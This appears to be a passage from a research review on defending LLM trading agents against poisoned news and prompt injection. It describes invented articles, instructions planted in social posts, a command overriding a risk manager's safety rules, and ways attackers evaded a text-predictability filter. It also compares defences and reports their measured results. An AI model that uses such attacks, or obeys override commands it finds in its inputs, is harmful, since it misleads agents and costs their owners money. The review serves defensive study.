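In the three-coordinator arrangement, one coordinator's forecast hardly changed, presumably because that coordinator focused on news and fundamentals. Another agent combined the three forecasts and gave less weight to outliers. When Sua and colleagues repeated the test with a small Qwen model, the single agent also lost far more than the three-coordinator arrangement.

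The ranking of the coordinator designs is less certain. Posts with randomly chosen positive or negative sentiment raised the return of the one-coordinator arrangement by 0.9 to 2.3 points, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The test also covered only Apple's stock, from 1 November to 1 December 2021. If the shares had fallen then, acting on the negative posts could have made money. Sua and colleagues argue that more stocks and months would mainly make the estimates more precise, but they acknowledge that a long falling market could give different results.

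Their measure of belief depends less on the market's direction. When 75% of the posts were negative, the social media analyst's forecast fell by 1.41 on their scale. The single coordinator's fell by 0.59, and the three coordinators' combined forecast fell by 0.40.

### Which agent the attacker reaches

Using separate analyst agents offers little protection if the attacker controls the agent that makes the final decision. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* tested this on a GPT-4.1 system of analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager, with four US stocks and Bitcoin over 61 trading days in early 2026. It measured the attack's success rate as the share of decisions that switched to the attacker's target, excluding decisions that already matched it.

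| Role attacked | What the attacker did | Target: sell | Target: buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Replaced a tenth of the articles with invented ones | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social media analyst | Added instructions to a tenth of the posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Made one side of a debate argue for the target | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Reversed its objective | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | Added a command to override its safety rules | 95.5% | 98.9% |

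Only the attacks on the two analysts were possible from outside the system. Replacing 80% of the news articles instead of 10% raised the attack's success rate for buying from 19.1% to only 30.6%, far below the rate for attacks on the risk manager, which made the final decision. Owners should therefore protect the risk manager's instructions especially well and add an independent check after its decision.

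A high success rate did not mean a large loss. In a simulated $100,000 portfolio, the median effect of one successful attack on the risk manager was zero, because a changed decision does not always change the portfolio's holdings.

*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* describes tests of the same five attacks on the same four roles, using six technology stocks, and also reports weaknesses in every role. The designs are so similar that it may be an earlier version of the same research.

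*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* also compared ways of combining the reports of three analysts when a tenth of the news articles were invented.

| How the reports are combined | GPT-4.1, sell | GPT-4.1, buy | Qwen3, sell | Qwen3, buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading one another's | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
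| One agent combines them | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

Majority voting works when the other two analysts agree on a different decision, because they outvote the misled one. But if one of them already favours buying, the misled analyst's vote to buy completes a majority. With GPT-4.1, at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying on 44.6% of the days counted, which is almost exactly the attack's success rate. When the attacker reached both the news and the social media analysts, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

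No arrangement was best for both models and both targets. Qwen3 had high rates when analysts revised their reports, possibly because a false claim can spread from one analyst to another, as in Wang and Saxena's debate. The Qwen3 results for buying are less reliable because they come from only 45 to 106 decisions each.

### Filings, other outlets and the source of the text

An agent can check many of the figures in a news item against the company's own accounts. If an edited item reports Brantholm's revenue as $2.24bn and the accounts give $2.16bn, the agent can reject the item without judging its style. US companies submit their accounts to a public database called EDGAR, so an agent could look them up automatically.

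The FinDVer results suggest that models can make such comparisons when they have the relevant paragraphs. But a trading agent would have to find those paragraphs itself, and the claims in FinDVer were not edited news. Filings also contain little information about tone, may not explain the cause of a result and often appear after the news. Bitcoin has no company accounts to check against.

An agent can compare outlets to check claims that are missing from the filings. If one outlet attributes Brantholm's growth to exchange rates and two others cite demand, the agent can wait or look for the company's statement. This check works only if the outlets obtained the information independently, so ten websites that reprint the same edited agency report count as one source. The agent can't confirm an exclusive story this way, even if it is true, because no other outlet has reported it.

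Lu and Zhang tested two related checks on their forecasting models, using invented articles. One accepted articles only from the 2,000 most common publishers in the archive. With five misleading articles per question, 74% of forecasts moved above 50% without this check and 14% did with it, which is about the level of random variation. When they put approved publishers' names on the same articles, the share rose to 77%. A list of trusted outlets is therefore useful only if the system can verify where an article came from.

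The other check made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. With one misleading article, it reduced the attack's success rate from 56% to 18%. With five, the success rate was still 52%, because the misleading forecasts often outnumbered the rest. The same would probably happen at AutoRedTrader's exposure rate of 69%.

A digital signature could verify the origin of a text. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a code from the exact text, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. The check would fail after any edit made after publication, whether it changes 8% to 12% or changes the tone by adding "remarkable". It would not catch an edit by the publisher or a false story that another website signs as its own. Wang and Saxena recommend acting only on claims that the company has signed, but note that the infrastructure for this does not yet exist. This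 rule would also exclude genuine early reports that the company has not signed.

### Limiting the size of a trade

A trade cap reduces the damage from misleading news without having to identify it. Wang and Saxena propose giving each item a trust score between 0 and 1. The score depends on whether the item fits the agent's market data, names the right company and agrees with other sources. The cap is

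largest change in position = trust score × buying power

For an item with a trust score of 0.3 and an agent with $20,000 of buying power, the cap limits a trade to 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000. Wang and Saxena did not test the cap. In their experiment, false bullish news led the agent to put about $16,000 into a stock. If the price then fell by 5%, the agent would lose $800 without the cap and $300 with it.

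A cap based on trust would probably be less effective against subtle edits than against invented news. An edited agency report about Brantholm names the right company and may agree with most other coverage. If its trust score were 0.9, the cap would be $18,000 and would not reduce a $16,000 trade. A fixed limit on every trade would not depend on the score.

Repeated attacks can also get around a limit on single trades. Three misleading items on three days could lead the agent to buy $18,000 of shares in steps of $6,000. The owner could prevent this by limiting the total position that depends on unconfirmed news. Sales need a separate rule, because a $6,000 cap would stop an agent with $16,000 of shares from selling them all at once after genuine bad news.

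### Which checks suit which edits

The second and third columns are inferences from how each check works. The last column gives the measured results, none of which are broken down by the seven types of edit.

| Check | Edits it could catch (inferred) | Edits it would probably miss (inferred) | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent prices | Reversed direction, if prices contradict it | Any edit that fits the trend | Changed decisions fell from 16 to 11 of 60, with all types of edit combined |
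| Aggregator over separate analysts | Reversed direction or altered figure, if another analyst has conflicting data | Replaced cause, shifted tone | Success fell from 75% to 9% for invented or slanted texts |
| Company filings | Reversed direction, altered figure, figure from the wrong period, swapped concept, wrong entity | Shifted tone, and often replaced cause | Two models judged 82% and 84% of claims correctly on FinDVer, a related task |
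| Other outlets | All except shifted tone, if independent reports exist | Shifted tone, edits to exclusive stories | No direct test |
| Verified origin | All seven, if someone edited the text after publication | Edits by the publisher | No test of signatures; a list of approved outlets failed when publisher names were forged |
| Trade cap | None, but it limits the trade | All seven | No test |

Text cleaning is missing from the table because it can remove disguised characters but cannot restore an edited meaning.

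### Counting the genuine news a check blocks

Researchers could apply Wang and Saxena's rule of a fixed false-positive rate by adjusting two filters until each blocks 5% of the same set of genuine news items, then seeing which leaves the lower attack success rate. They should also show how the results change as the filters become stricter.

Wang and Saxena's attacks changed 70% of the agent's decisions when the researchers told it to trade aggressively, and 28% when they told it to trade only with high confidence. However, the cautious agent may have reacted less to all news. Without a test on genuine news that should change a decision, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

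Their aggregator result has a similar gap. They estimate its false-positive rate at about 0%, because its decisions on clean news matched the single agent's for all eight stocks. But no errors in eight decisions is also consistent with a true rate as high as about 30%. The single agent would have traded only one of the eight stocks, so the test provides little evidence about whether the aggregator would act on important genuine news.

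Wang and Saxena also write that a text filter would be a material improvement on the aggregator if it halved the attack success rate while blocking at most 5% of genuine news. By their own figures, such a filter would be worse than the aggregator. Halving the single agent's rate of 61.7% would leave about 31%, while the aggregator's rate is 9.5%, with almost no measured loss of genuine news.

A fair test needs enough genuine news items, including true reports of unusual events, which a check is most likely to block. Measuring a false-positive rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 genuine items. For a check that changes decisions without blocking items, such as the price summary, researchers could count how often it stops the agent from acting correctly on genuine news.

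The test also needs an attacker who adapts to the check. Lu and Zhang used a filter that flagged text whose wording was unusually predictable to a language model, with the threshold set to block 5% of genuine articles. The filter removed all the invented articles at first, but only 31% after Lu and Zhang generated them with more randomness. The articles that passed still moved 67% of forecasts above 50%. A subtle edit might pass such a filter even if the attacker did nothing to evade it.

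### What delay costs

Looking up a filing, waiting for another outlet or consulting several analysts takes time, and the price may move before the agent trades. Wang and Saxena say that the advantage from news disappears within seconds to minutes, but they did not measure the cost of delay. In their two-month simulation, the agent used information available at one day's close and traded at the next available opening price, so a ten-minute check overnight would not have delayed its trades.

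Suppose a faster trader receives genuine good news about Brantholm that will raise the share price by 2%, and half of the rise happens during a five-minute check. A $16,000 purchase earns $320 if the agent buys immediately and $160 if it waits. Suppose also that acting on a false item loses $320 and that the check catches every false item. Waiting then earns more on average than buying immediately only if more than a third of the items are false.

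The agent could instead buy $6,000 of shares immediately and the other $10,000 after the check. It would earn $220 on genuine news and lose $120 on a false item. In this example, whatever share of the news is false, either buying at once or waiting earns at least as much on average as splitting the purchase. But splitting limits the cost of a wrong guess for an owner who does not know how much of the news is false.
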